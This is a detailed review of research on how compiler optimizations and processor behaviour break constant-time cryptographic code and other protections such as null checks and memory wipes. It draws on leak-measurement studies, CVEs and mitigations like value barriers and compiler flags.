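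Geimer and Maurice ran each of the 152 resulting binaries with 16 random secrets under Microwalk, a tool that records what a program does in each run and reports the instructions where the recordings differ. Compilers often copy code when inlining functions or unrolling loops, so one mistake can appear in many places in a binary. To count each mistake only once, they matched each reported instruction to its line in the source. They then put the affected functions into Compiler Explorer, an online tool that displays the program after each compiler pass.

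Clang 18 broke the two BearSSL lookups and a small function from Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, while Clang 12 broke none of the three. GCC's violations were mostly the same in both versions. Geimer and Maurice conclude that newer versions of LLVM break constant-time code more often, but that the increase is small.

One explanation for the leak in the Kyber function is cmov conversion. Bernstein thinks the trigger was a July 2022 change to Clang that replaces `(-(X & 1)) & Y` with a choice between zero and Y, but he hasn't confirmed this by testing the versions before and after. The two explanations are compatible, because the 2022 change creates a choice that cmov conversion can turn into a branch.

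Geimer and Maurice wanted a remedy that needed no changes to the source code or the compiler. They used command-line options to disable three optimizations in each compiler:

| Compiler | Optimization | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Clang | Loop unswitching | `-mllvm --unswitch-threshold=1` |
| Clang | Loop vectorization | `-fno-vectorize` |
| Clang | cmov conversion | `-mllvm --x86-cmov-converter=false` and `-mllvm --disable-cgp-select2branch=true` |
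| GCC | Loop unswitching | `-fno-unswitch-loops` |
| GCC | Jump threading | `-fno-thread-jumps` |
| GCC | Path splitting | `-fno-split-paths` |

InstCombine stays on, so Clang still replaces masks with `select` instructions. The options are meant to make Clang compile each `select` to a conditional move.

With Clang 18 and GCC 13 at `-O3`, these options removed every violation that the compilers had introduced into the constant-time benchmarks. Only the RSA lookup required disabling vectorization. With Clang, BearSSL ran 0.80% slower on average with vectorization on and 3.30% slower with it off, while MbedTLS slowed by less than 1% either way. With GCC, the average slowdowns were 0.43% for BearSSL and 1.14% for MbedTLS.

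Geimer and Maurice call the slowdown negligible because the standard deviations for BearSSL under Clang, 4.98 and 8.22 percentage points, were much larger than the average losses. But the standard deviations appear to measure variation between the library's operations. If so, some operations may have slowed down considerably more than the average, and a project that depends on a particular operation should measure it separately.

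The remedy has other limits. Geimer and Maurice identified the responsible passes by hand and say they may have missed some. Microwalk can't find a leak in code that a test run never reaches, and one leak can hide another. Several of the Clang options are undocumented. The options also can't repair source code that wasn't constant-time.

The study's most serious limit may be that it covers only processors that have a conditional move, because Microwalk handles only 64-bit x86 programs. Schneider and colleagues report that on RISC-V and MIPS, LLVM's back end implements `select` with a branch. Disabling the three passes probably wouldn't help there, because InstCombine would still create the `select` instructions.

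### The first demonstrations

Geimer and Maurice's small examples included the selection functions that Simon and colleagues had used in 2018 to show that compilers undo constant-time code. Neither compiler broke them in Geimer and Maurice's tests. The results differ because Simon and colleagues had compiled for the i386, an old 32-bit processor without a conditional move instruction.

They wrote the selection function in four ways. The first spread the mask arithmetic over several small functions, and the second did it all in one. The third multiplied x by the secret bit and y by one minus the bit. The fourth made the mask by subtracting the bit from zero. They compiled each version both as part of a library and inlined into the calling code, which gave eight builds for every compiler version and setting. The table shows how many of the eight contained a branch at `-O2`, a common optimization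 level. This number depended on whether the programmer had declared the secret bit as a `bool`, C's type for true-or-false values, or as an ordinary integer.

| Compiler | Builds with a branch, `bool` | Builds with a branch, integer |
|---|---|---|
| Clang 3.0 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Clang 3.3 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Clang 3.9 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Without optimization, none of the builds had a branch. Using an integer protected all the library builds but not all the inlined ones. The calling code still held the condition as a `bool`, and inlining exposed that type to the optimizer.

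The version split across several functions was the only one that never acquired a branch, although the single-function version did the same arithmetic. But splitting up code does not always make it safe. Schneider and colleagues tried small changes to a widely copied piece of mask arithmetic that every compiler in their study had left intact, and a leak appeared when they moved the masked select into its own function. They found no way to tell from the source alone whether a pattern was safe.

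Bernstein doesn't find the 2018 examples convincing. They start from code with a secret `bool`, which would normally come from a secret comparison, and NaCl's rules already forbade those comparisons. He argues that a good demonstration should start from code without a secret `bool`. Simon and colleagues had also supported their warning about compiler upgrades with a leak found in 2015 in code compiled with Microsoft's compiler. Bernstein points out that this leak came from a multiplication routine in Microsoft's library, and that there was no evidence that an upgrade had caused it. These criticisms of the evidence available in 2018 are fair, but GCC's change to shifts and Clang's treatment of BearSSL and Kyber have since provided the kind of example he asked for.

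### Why hiding the choice stops working

Pornin's example of a compiler undoing a mask uses code derived from BearSSL, a library Pornin wrote. The function copies one array over another if a secret number c isn't zero. It makes its mask from the top bit of c OR −c, which worked when Pornin wrote the library in about 2015. Clang 18.1.3 reduces this formula to a test for zero. It also detects that the loop either copies the whole array or does nothing, so the compiled function returns immediately if c is zero and otherwise calls the standard copying routine.

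Pornin then gives a formula that Clang 18.1.3 doesn't simplify. It condenses the secret number into a value from 0 to 3, which is zero only if the number was zero, and raises that value to the fourth power modulo 5. The fourth powers of 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 16 and 81, which all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, while zero stays zero. The result is again a bit that can be turned into a mask. This takes more computation than the old formula, and its protection may not last, because a compiler could try all four values and discover that the result is always 0 or 1.

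Pornin argues that this is why hiding the choice is "a fool's errand". Hiding it works only if the compiler analyzes the code well enough to translate it efficiently but not well enough to find the shortcut, and compilers keep getting better at finding shortcuts. Bernstein also expects that as more programmers replace branches with shifts, compiler developers looking for common code to speed up will target those shifts.

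Some direct evidence suggests that newer compiler versions break constant-time code more often. In *The disappearance of constant-time execution*, Dankbaar (2024) compiled the same cryptographic code with several versions of Clang and checked it with TIMECOP, a tool that reports branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets. Of 1,665 tests per version, 20 failed with Clang 15, 28 with Clang 16, and 30 with each of Clang 17 and 18. None of the failures occurred with optimization off. These versions span only about a year and a half, and the thesis doesn't cover GCC.

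GCC can also defeat simple attempts at constant-time code. *Trust the Math, Fear the Compiler* (Meusel, 2026) tests a comparison of two passwords with GCC 15.2 at `-O3`. The first version continues after a mismatch and updates a boolean with `match = match && (a == b)`, but GCC restores the early exit. This version is a weak defence, since `&&` skips its right-hand side when the left is false. The next version uses integer masks. GCC produces no secret-dependent branch, but it simplifies the mask formula back to a test of whether `a` and `b` differ.

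Meusel, who helps maintain Botan, finally passes the values through an empty block of assembly declared as modifying them. GCC doesn't analyze assembly, so it must treat the values as unknown and leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Meusel calls the resulting source code "a mess" and asks how anyone is supposed to maintain it.

Programmers call this device a *value barrier*. According to Bernstein, Google's library BoringSSL added some in 2019 to protect its masked selects. A future compiler could discard the empty assembly, although Bernstein knows of no version of GCC or Clang that does. A barrier at the final selection is also too late if the compiler has already determined that the condition has only two values, because the compiler can introduce a branch at that earlier point.

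Bernstein's cryptoint library therefore tries to keep the compiler from discovering that there are only two possible values. Suppose a program needs a mask that is all ones if a 64-bit number is negative and all zeros otherwise. The usual method shifts the number right by 63 places, leaving only copies of its sign bit. The library shifts by 58 places, adds a global variable, and shifts by another 5. The variable is always zero, so adding it doesn't change the result. But the variable is marked `volatile`, so the compiled code has to read it each time, and the compiler can't assume that it is zero.

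LLVM never adopted the constant-time selection function that Simon and colleagues built for it. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a newer attempt.

Bernstein accepts that a future compiler may defeat cryptoint too, and recommends testing every compiled program for leaks. Unlike Pornin, he thinks the disguises are still worth having. They make failures less frequent and put the code that needs fixing in one place. In the collection of cryptographic software that Bernstein maintains, 7,026 lines already call the library. If a compiler starts simplifying one of the library's formulas, a programmer can fix that formula without rewriting those lines.

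## How often have compilers broken constant-time code, and with what harm?

Researchers found the leaks in BearSSL and Kyber by looking closely at a few functions. To learn how common such leaks are across whole libraries, Schneider and colleagues studied eight cryptographic libraries as they stood in March 2023: HACL\*, Libsodium, Botan, BearSSL, BoringSSL, OpenSSL, WolfSSL and MbedTLS. According to their documentation, all eight aim to resist side channels, at least in their source code.

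Schneider's team compiled the libraries for six processor architectures: 32- and 64-bit x86, 32- and 64-bit ARM, RISC-V, and MIPS. They used nine versions of GCC and 14 of LLVM, at up to seven optimization levels, for a planned total of 6,608 binaries. Most binaries contain several algorithms, and the team counted each test of one algorithm in one binary as an experiment, so they planned 44,604 experiments. Compiler errors and lack of memory stopped some of the work, leaving 5,716 binaries and 37,818 completed experiments (84.8% of those planned).

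In each experiment, the researchers ran the algorithm eight times in an emulator, changing the secret key and keeping everything else fixed, including the random numbers. Any difference in the branches taken or the memory addresses used therefore had to come from the key. They then removed the leaks they had traced to the source code, leaving only those the compiler had introduced.

Of the 5,716 binaries, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one secret-dependent memory access. A binary can have both, so the share with either kind of leak is between 7.5% and 13.9%. These figures don't estimate how much of the software in use leaks, because a binary from a ten-year-old compiler targeting MIPS counts as much in the experiment as one from a current compiler targeting a laptop.

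### What the total of 13,341 counts

Schneider and colleagues also report a total of 13,341 issues but warn that it is exaggerated. Inlining can copy one leak to many places, and every binary containing the leak adds to the count. On MIPS, the same few issues in Botan's X25519 key-agreement code appeared more than 100 times in every experiment. That code (5,000 issues) and HACL\*'s RSA code (6,729) together account for 88% of the total. Five other Botan algorithms have exactly 26 issues each, probably because their tests all called the same routine for decoding hexadecimal text.

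The method also misses leaks. Because the random numbers never change, it can't detect a leak that depends on them, and in some signature schemes an attacker who learns the random number behind a signature can work out the key. Eight runs may be too few to trigger a rare case. Once two runs take different branches, the tool ignores everything until they rejoin. It doesn't examine the C library or look for variable-time instructions. The team also excluded functions whose source code leaked, so they may have missed leaks that the compiler added to those functions. They checked many of the reported issues by hand and found no false alarms.

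Five libraries had issues, and OpenSSL, WolfSSL and MbedTLS had none. This is only weak evidence that those three stay secure when compiled, because the study left out code that uses *blinding*, which mixes a random number into the calculation so that its timing reveals nothing useful. All three use blinding to protect RSA and P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, and every issue in HACL\*, BearSSL and BoringSSL was in code for one of those two.

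Libsodium had only two issues. Its developers test it on more than 20 platforms, which Schneider's team think helps. The team add that the comparison may be unfair, because Libsodium is the smallest of the eight libraries and doesn't support P-256.

### Verified source code that leaked

HACL\* was the most surprising of the five because its developers had formally verified that its source code was free of these side channels. The leak was in a routine that uses a mask to copy one of two numbers, and HACL\* needs this routine for both key exchange and signatures on P-256. When LLVM 14 and 15 optimized it for size on 32-bit ARM and MIPS, the compiled code used the secret condition to calculate which address to read from. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86, LLVM produced a branch instead. Schneider and colleagues then found signs of a similar leak in a newer version of the library, this time on 64-bit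 x86 as well, though they weren't certain of the cause.

The proof is about the source code, so the compiler's output doesn't contradict it. HACL\*'s developers advise people to use a formally verified compiler such as CompCert, but many people compile the library with GCC or Clang, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the machine code they run.

### Which processors and compilers

Leaks were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 than on the more popular architectures. RISC-V had more leaking binaries than 64-bit x86 or either kind of ARM, even though it was tested in fewer than half as many experiments. Schneider and colleagues suggest this is because library developers focus on the popular processors. The compilers' back ends must also matter, since LLVM turns a `select` into a branch on RISC-V and MIPS. But even on 64-bit x86, BearSSL's RSA code leaked with LLVM 13, 14 and 15 at every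 setting that enabled optimization.

Older compilers introduced fewer leaks. The number jumped with LLVM 12, which began replacing mask arithmetic with `select` much more aggressively. Still, compilers up to ten years old introduced some of the leaks, and apparently nobody had reported them.

Turning optimization off reduced the number of leaks but didn't remove them all, although these tests were less complete because the slow binaries often exhausted the machines' memory. One of the remaining leaks was in Botan's addition of 128-bit numbers. On MIPS and 32-bit x86, even with no optimization, GCC produced code that skipped part of the addition when there was nothing to carry. This leak is weak evidence against optimizers because Botan's source finds the carry by comparing two secret numbers, which the old NaCl rules already forbade.

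BoringSSL's P-256 source code branches on a condition made of several parts, which recent versions of LLVM split into two branches on 32-bit processors. An attacker who sees which branch the program took learns which part of the condition held. C doesn't require the whole condition to be checked in one step, though the programmer may have assumed the program would do so.

### Why other counts differ

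In *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz report much higher rates, with violations in 93 of 127 algorithms and 1,845 of 12,917 tests. Their system, DOCC, compiles code for x86 processors with up to seven compilers and then applies several detection tools in turn.

The numbers differ mainly because they also count leaks already present in the source. For example, every library they tested implements the ciphers Aria and Camellia with lookup tables, which leak regardless of the compiler. They also tested 28 implementations of the finalists in a US government competition for lightweight cryptography. Sixteen leaked with every compiler, and whether another 11 leaked depended on the compiler or its settings.

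In their tests of 24 short pieces of code, a third of the samples that looked safe in C produced a leaking binary, while 56% of those that were unsafe in C produced a safe one. With GCC, the leaks disappeared because they were artificial and the optimizer could delete them as useless, so programmers shouldn't expect the same result with real code. These deletions may also explain why Gerlach and colleagues saw slightly more violations from GCC at low optimization levels, whereas Schneider and colleagues, who had filtered out source-level leaks, saw fewer without optimization.

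Both studies can be right about BearSSL, where they also seem to disagree. Gerlach's team tested its ciphers and hash functions and found support for its claim to be constant-time. Schneider's team counted 507 issues, all in its RSA and elliptic-curve code.

DOCC also found a silent loss that no optimizer caused. OpenSSL's `no-asm` build option leaves out its handwritten assembly, so its AES encryption falls back on table lookups that depend on the key. OpenSSL documents this only in a changelog. Gerlach and colleagues found the option in several projects, including the web server nginx and the Monero cryptocurrency's desktop wallet. OpenSSL acknowledged the finding but considered it the responsibility of the projects that use the option. Monero stopped using the option.

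Dankbaar's count of failures across successive Clang versions comes closest to isolating the optimizer's effect, because all the failing code had passed without optimization. The count rose from 20 to 30, but six of the ten additional failures are the same routine in six sizes, and the other four come from four other pieces of code. The trend is therefore based on about five programs, and it agrees with the larger study mainly in its direction.

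| Study | Processors | Compilers | Leaks already in the source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Six architectures | GCC 5–13, LLVM 5–18 | Mostly removed | Branches in 7.5% of binaries, memory accesses in 6.4% |
| Gerlach and colleagues | x86 | Seven, including GCC and Clang | Counted | Violations in 14.3% of tests |
| Dankbaar | 64-bit x86 | Clang 15–18 | None among the failures | Failures in 1.2% to 1.8% of tests |

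One routine that failed Dankbaar's tests, the one that comes in six sizes, belongs to NTRU Prime, a family of encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers. OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, adopted one of these schemes as part of its default key exchange and copied the reference code. That code failed when Dankbaar compiled it with Clang 17 and settings close to OpenSSH's. Dankbaar couldn't get a usable result from OpenSSH itself, so it remained unclear whether OpenSSH leaks in practice. OpenSSH also combines the scheme with X25519, so an attacker who broke only one of the two would not have the session key.

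### A secret key in ten minutes

Nearly everything counted so far is a difference between two recordings of a program, but in one case someone went on to extract a key. ML-KEM, the standardized form of Kyber, lets two parties agree on a secret key. Its reference code uses a mask to turn each bit of a 256-bit secret message into either zero or a fixed number. Purnal (2024) reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that Clang 15 to 18 could compile the mask into a branch that depends on the secret.

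Purnal's demonstration recovered a complete secret key for ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the scheme, in less than ten minutes on a laptop. It ran on the same machine as its target and needed only the total time of each decapsulation, the operation in which the owner of the secret key recovers the shared secret. PQShield, the post-quantum software company where Purnal worked, notes that one might expect noise to hide the timing difference, because a decapsulation takes more than 100,000 processor cycles and calls the leaking function only once.

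The leak appeared when Clang optimized for size, when it used the low setting `-O1`, and when it used higher settings with loop vectorization switched off. At plain `-O2` and `-O3`, the binary contained both a branching version and a vectorized one, and the vectorized one seems to be what runs. Loop vectorization, which helped to break BearSSL's RSA lookup, therefore protected ML-KEM, and a project could become vulnerable by optimizing for size.

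Kyber's developers repaired the reference code by moving the choice into a separate file, so that Clang couldn't determine that the condition had only two values. PQShield notified the maintainers of several libraries that contained copies of the function, including WolfSSL, Amazon's AWS-LC, and liboqs, a collection of post-quantum algorithms. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw in liboqs as *CVE-2024-36405*. Within two hours of the announcement, Bernstein asked whether the repair would fail for anyone who used link-time optimization, which lets the compiler analyze all the files together.

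In the discussion under Purnal's announcement, Michael Scott soon posted another example, a selection function that Clang compiled to a branch on RISC-V. The function came from Fiat-Crypto, a tool that generates cryptographic code along with a proof that it is correct. Bernstein replied that the function applied C's "not" operator to a secret, which breaks the rule against turning secrets into true-or-false values. He also began automatically checking 1,307 implementations on each machine that regularly ran his benchmarks. By July 2024, the checks had found new timing variations in a wide range of algorithms on a machine with Clang 16.

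### The Botan and cmov advisories

Two of the leaks that Schneider and colleagues found in Botan have public vulnerability records. NVD's *CVE-2024-50382* covers the skipped XOR on RISC-V. GCVE's *CVE-2024-50383* (2024) covers the 128-bit addition, which can leak only on 32-bit processors. Botan 3.6.0 fixed both with a patch that Mind's *CVE-2024-50382* lists under a title beginning "Add more value barriers". Botan's *Security Advisories* includes neither leak, although it includes several side channels that came from the source code. MITRE, not the Botan project, assigned the CVE number for the addition.

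A case from January 2026 involved cmov, a Rust package designed to provide conditional moves that the compiler is not supposed to turn into branches. On some processors, cmov uses the processor's conditional instructions. On 32-bit ARM, it relied on mask arithmetic and on `black_box`, a Rust function meant to keep the optimizer from making assumptions about a value. RustSec's *Non-constant-time code generation on ARM32 targets* explains that LLVM inserted a branch anyway. NVD's *CVE-2026-23519* (2026) lists the affected processors as the Cortex-M0, M0+ and M1, designs for small embedded devices. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-23519* (2026), the person who reported the flaw had found no other affected target but hadn't checked all those that Rust supports.

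Version 0.4.4 of cmov used `black_box` differently, which RustSec describes as a "tactical mitigation". Version 0.4.5 rewrote the mask-making function in assembly, where the compiler can't add a branch.

Writing constant-time code in assembly keeps the compiler from changing its timing, but programmers then have to get data sizes right without the compiler's help. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0212* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in libcrux-secrets, another Rust package with constant-time selection. Its assembly for 64-bit ARM tested an 8-bit value with an instruction that reads 32 bits, so the function could select the wrong value if the other 24 bits weren't zero.

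The severity scores for these flaws are hard to reconcile. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw in Botan's addition at 5.9 out of 10 (medium) in *CVE-2024-50383* (2024) and the one in cmov at 9.8 (critical) in *CVE-2026-23519* (2026). Yet in both cases, the compiled code branches on a secret, which the programmer had tried to avoid. The higher score may reflect that other packages build on cmov and could pass it any secret, but it isn't evidence that anyone can exploit the flaw. RustSec's proof of concept for cmov reproduces the branch but doesn't recover a key.

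### Does a leak matter if nobody can use it?

Some experts think the subject gets too much attention. In August 2024, a member of a cryptography mailing list asked how much hostile software people really run alongside their cryptographic programs. Gutmann (2024), in *Compiler optimization side channel*, replied that side channels rank very low among the attacks that need dealing with. Gutmann had been unable to identify any case of such an attack actually occurring.

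When Schneider and colleagues reported the leaks to the developers of BearSSL, BoringSSL and Botan, they wrote that they didn't know whether any of them was exploitable. They consider this irrelevant to their question, which was whether constant-time programming survives compilation. But exploitability matters a good deal for judging harm, and readers can learn almost nothing about it from their percentages.

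The objection is strongest for a personal computer, where a hostile program usually has easier ways to steal a key than timing another program. It is weaker for a cloud server that runs several customers' software on one processor, or for a device the attacker owns. The lack of known cases also doesn't show that no attacks have happened, since a timing attack may leave nothing in a log.

PQShield's attack on ML-KEM refutes the narrower argument that a single branch is too small to matter. The attack needed only the total running time. Local attackers can also watch the processor's caches and its branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which way a branch will go, or slow the program down to enlarge the timing difference. We don't know how many of the other leaks would yield a key with the same effort, and for most of them nobody has published an attempt.

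Attackers' tools have also improved. Schneider's team cite techniques that follow a program one instruction at a time. A leak that is harmless today may therefore become exploitable later. By then, the binary may be running on machines that nobody updates, and fixing the source code doesn't change copies already compiled.

It is hard even to tell which copies are affected. Debian's *CVE-2024-50382* still lists the version of Botan in Debian 11 as vulnerable, while later releases have the fix. But that listing refers to the source code. The leak appeared when Clang compiled the code for RISC-V, and Debian normally compiles its packages with GCC, so its binaries may never have contained the branch. Someone who uses an untested compiler on a version not listed as vulnerable gets no warning. Schneider's team recommend that library developers state, for each release, which processors, compilers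 and settings they have tested it on.

In Botan 3.14.0, from November 2026, the developers marked many more secrets for automatic constant-time checks, but their automated tests stopped building the library for 32-bit MIPS, where Schneider's team had found most of Botan's leaks. In the *Release Notes*, the developers also list fixes for several more minor side channels, including a secret-dependent branch in the signature code, without saying whether a compiler caused any of them.

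## Which other protections have compilers and processors optimized away?

Compilers have undone many protections besides constant-time code. They have deleted checks for null pointers and overflows, moved a division ahead of the test that guarded it, and removed code that wiped passwords from memory. For *Silent Bugs Matter* (2023), Xu, Lu and colleagues searched for such cases in the public bug trackers of GCC and LLVM and in the descriptions of nearly a million changes to the Linux kernel. GCC and LLVM developers usually close these reports as invalid. After filtering, the team spent about 1,500 hours reviewing the remaining 4,827 candidates by hand.

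The team counted a bug only if the program was secure without optimization, an optimization made it insecure, and the compiler had followed the rules of the language. They found 122 such bugs. They grouped bugs with the same cause and effect into 48 kinds, and could reproduce 34 of those kinds. The three classes that D'Silva and colleagues had worked out by reasoning cover at most 69% of the 122 bugs.

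### Two root causes

Xu and colleagues call the first root cause an *implicit specification*, meaning that the compiler relies on an assumption that conflicts with what the programmer meant. Usually it assumes that the program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, but it can also make wrong assumptions about ordinary code. For example, the Postgres database checked for a zero divisor before a division and called an error-reporting function if it found one. That function never returns, so the division was safe. GCC assumed that the function does return, as most functions do, and on SPARC processors it moved the division ahead of the check. A zero divisor then crashed the program before the check could report the error.

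The second root cause is an *orthogonal specification*, where the language's semantics don't cover the security property at all. A compiler can change how long a secret stays in memory or how long a branch takes without assuming anything.

Whether ordinary tests can catch the failure depends on its root cause. Running the Postgres code with a divisor of zero exposes the crash, but deleting a key wipe doesn't change the program's output.

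| Root cause | What the compiler did | Bugs from compilers' trackers | Bugs from Linux changes | Share of all 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit specification | Removed security code | 50 | 10 | 49% |
| Implicit specification | Reordered security code | 4 | 6 | 8% |
| Implicit specification | Introduced unsafe instructions | 12 | 13 | 20% |
| Orthogonal specification | Let sensitive data outlive or leave its place | 2 | 19 | 17% |
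| Orthogonal specification | Changed timing | 0 | 5 | 4% |
| Orthogonal specification | Exposed code to a processor side channel | 0 | 1 | 1% |

Implicit specifications account for 95 of the 122 bugs (78%), but the proportion varies by source. Only 2 of the 68 bugs from the compilers' trackers involve an orthogonal specification, compared with 25 of the 54 from Linux. Xu and colleagues suspect that programmers already know about such cases and choose not to report them to compiler developers. Timing bugs make up a small share, probably because neither source covers the cryptographic libraries in which other researchers found many leaks. These shares reflect what people report, so they may not show how often compilers cause each kind of damage.

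Of the bugs, 49.2% can crash a program, 20.5% can make it hang, 20.5% can leak information, and 9.8% can bypass a security check. People notice crashes and hangs, but an attacker may be the first to trigger one.

### The null check that GCC deleted

The best-known deletion of a security check happened in Linux in 2009. A driver for virtual network devices contained code like this:

```
s = tun.sk                        (read a field through the pointer tun)
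if tun is null: return an error
...                               (write to an address based on tun)
```

The first two lines are in the wrong order, so the program uses the pointer before checking it. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) explains why this would normally have been a mild bug. A null pointer refers to address zero, which the kernel keeps off limits, so the first line would have stopped the process. If an attacker had made address zero readable, the check on the second line would still have caught the null pointer.

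GCC removed that check. Using a null pointer is undefined in C, so GCC inferred from the first line that `tun` couldn't be null and that the second line was redundant. Without the check, an attacker with an ordinary account could gain the kernel's privileges. *Null pointers, one month later* (Corbet, 2009) reported that the flaw reached relatively few users because the affected kernel version had not spread widely.

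This flaw came partly from a bug already in the source, but GCC also removed the check without warning. Sabin (2009), in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, asked why a compiler that could determine that a check was useless didn't warn about it.

### Checks that may disappear later

Wang's team built a tool, Stack, that gives this kind of warning. It simplifies a program twice, first without assuming that undefined behaviour never happens, then with that assumption. The team call code that disappears only the second time *unstable code*, because whether it survives depends on how far a compiler takes the assumption.

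Between July 2012 and March 2013, Wang and colleagues ran Stack on widely used software, including the Linux kernel, Postgres and the Python interpreter. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 of the bugs it found. Some of these caused trouble at every optimization setting, including off. Others were "time bombs", checks that no compiler in the study deleted yet. Of Stack's 68 reports on Postgres, 29 concerned checks that compilers from Intel and PathScale already deleted, and 26 were time bombs.

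Compilers delete more safety checks as they improve. Researchers wrote six small examples of such checks, including whether x + 100 is less than x, a common way to detect overflow. A version of GCC from 2001 deleted one of the six, and a version from 2013 deleted five.

Stack also found unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 Debian packages that contain C or C++ (40%). That figure counts every package with at least one warning, and some warnings concern time bombs or checks that really are redundant, so it doesn't mean that 40% of the packages were vulnerable.

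Many programmers don't know that compilers assume undefined behaviour never happens. In a survey of 62 C programmers by Xu and colleagues, 90.3% knew what undefined behaviour was, but only 48.4% knew about this assumption and 41.9% knew that it can introduce security bugs. Of the 23 who had met such a bug, more than half had at least once needed over two hours to solve one, or had never solved it. Respondents rated who was responsible on a scale from 1 (the programmer) to 9 (the compiler). Their average ratings were slightly towards the compiler, at 5.81 for bugs from undefined behaviour and 5.87 for those from orthogonal specifications. They had used C for seven years on average, and many were researchers or graduate students in related fields, so C programmers in general may know less.

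Switching optimization off doesn't fully solve the problem either. With GCC, it stopped only 67.7% of the bugs that Xu and colleagues tested, because compilers make some of these changes even at their lowest setting. It also made programs take about three times as long to run.

### Wiping secrets from memory

Programmers were already discussing deleted memory wipes in November 2002, the month GCC's developers rejected a complaint about one. On a security mailing list, Michael Howard described how an optimizer had removed a `memset` that cleared a password. Tedesco (2002), in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work*, replied that the version of GCC in Red Hat Linux 7.3 didn't seem to do this, and asked whether an optimizer should remove function calls at all.

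Linux developers later added a function for wiping memory, `memzero_explicit`, and had to patch it twice. The original version filled memory with zeros and then passed the pointer through an empty block of assembly, the kind of value barrier that programmers also use to protect constant-time code.

The first patch followed *kernel RNG and its secrets* (mancha, 2015), a March report of tests in which GCC 4.8.2 still deleted the code that wrote the zeros. The barrier hid the value of the pointer but not the memory it pointed to, and GCC could discard the barrier because nothing used its result. One developer suggested marking the barrier as `volatile`, which would force GCC to keep it, but when another tried this in a small program, the zeros were still missing. The version that worked declared that the barrier's assembly code might read or write any memory.

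That declaration was not enough for LLVM. The program had never passed the buffer's address to the assembly, so LLVM could infer that the assembly couldn't reach the buffer and delete the writes that zeroed it. The second patch therefore passed the address to the assembly. Borkmann (2018) explained this change in *lib*, a copy of the patch for an older kernel.

Xu and colleagues cite the two patches as evidence that optimizers can defeat a protection repeatedly, but neither failure seems to have reached a working kernel. `memzero_explicit` was in a separate file, so the compiler couldn't analyze it while compiling the code that called it. In the discussion of mancha's report, Borkmann inspected a compiled kernel and found that it still made the call and wrote the zeros, and he later described the LLVM problem as "more of a theoretical issue". The patches were a precaution in case link-time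 optimization removed the separation between files.

In *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017) examined eleven security programs and libraries with a version of Clang they had modified to report the stores it deleted. The wiping functions in NSS, OpenVPN, Kerberos and Libsodium could each fail in at least one configuration. Kerberos relied on the same barrier that Linux had replaced because of LLVM. Tarsnap, Libgcrypt, Crypto++ and Tor had effective functions but didn't use them everywhere. Only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL used an effective function consistently. In total, Clang deleted 51 wipes, and the team judged that 32 of these were meant to clear sensitive data.

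No two projects used the same set of techniques. Some compiled the wiping function separately, which link-time optimization can defeat. Before version 1.0.2, OpenSSL overwrote memory with values computed from a running counter so that the compiler would treat the writes as useful, but this was notoriously slow. The C library musl hashes a test password straight after the real one, so that the second calculation overwrites whatever the first left on the stack and in registers. In glibc, the usual C library on Linux, a function clears a user's secret key with an ordinary `memset` just before it returns. A bug report on Sourceware points to this wipe and cites the study by Yang and colleagues.

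None of the flaws that Yang and colleagues reported received a CVE number, because an attacker would need another flaw to read the leftover memory. In January 2016, OpenSSH fixed a vulnerability that combined two such flaws. A malicious server could read users' private keys because a bug disclosed memory that OpenSSH had tried and failed to wipe.

### Processors that run ahead

The bug in the last row of the table involves both a compiler and a processor. When a programmer writes a choice between several numbered cases, the compiler turns it into a check that the number is in range, followed by a jump to a location taken from a table of addresses. The translation is correct, but a processor may jump before it finishes the check.

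Processors run ahead like this because waiting would slow them down. Pornin explains that a modern processor can hold hundreds of small operations at once and start each one as soon as its inputs are ready. When it reaches a branch whose condition hasn't been computed yet, it predicts the outcome from past behaviour and carries on, which is called *speculative execution*. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

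Like a compiler, a processor is an optimizer. It must produce the same values as running the program one instruction at a time, and it is designed to do so as fast as possible. Those values don't include the contents of its caches, so when the processor undoes a wrong prediction, the data it loaded while following that prediction can stay in the cache.

Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, relies on those traces. Suppose a program reads from an array only if an index is within bounds. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass, it may read past the end of the array, where a secret could be stored, and use what it finds to choose the next address to read. It soon discards both results, but the data from the second address stays in the cache. An attacker who can tell which address loads faster learns something about the secret.

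Code can obey all three constant-time rules and still leak through speculation, because programmers apply the rules to the path the program is supposed to take. In the definition that compares pairs of runs, leakage(p, s) normally covers only that path. A leakage model that accounts for Spectre must also include branches and memory accesses on paths the processor starts by mistake.

### Processors that act on data

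The second constant-time rule forbids memory addresses that depend on secrets, but some processors create such addresses themselves. Processors have long fetched data before a program needs it, such as the next few items in a list. A *data-dependent prefetcher* also examines the data. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher loads whatever is stored there, even if the program never uses the value as an address. This speeds up programs that follow chains of pointers, but the value may be part of a secret calculation.

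GoFetch, an attack published in 2024, exploited this behaviour in Apple's M-series processors. The attacker chooses inputs so that a value in the middle of a calculation looks like an address only if a guess about the key is right. The state of the cache then shows whether the prefetcher acted on the value. The attack recovered keys from constant-time implementations of older and post-quantum schemes. Pornin adds that recent Intel processors also have a data-dependent prefetcher, though nobody had published a working attack on it by March 2025.

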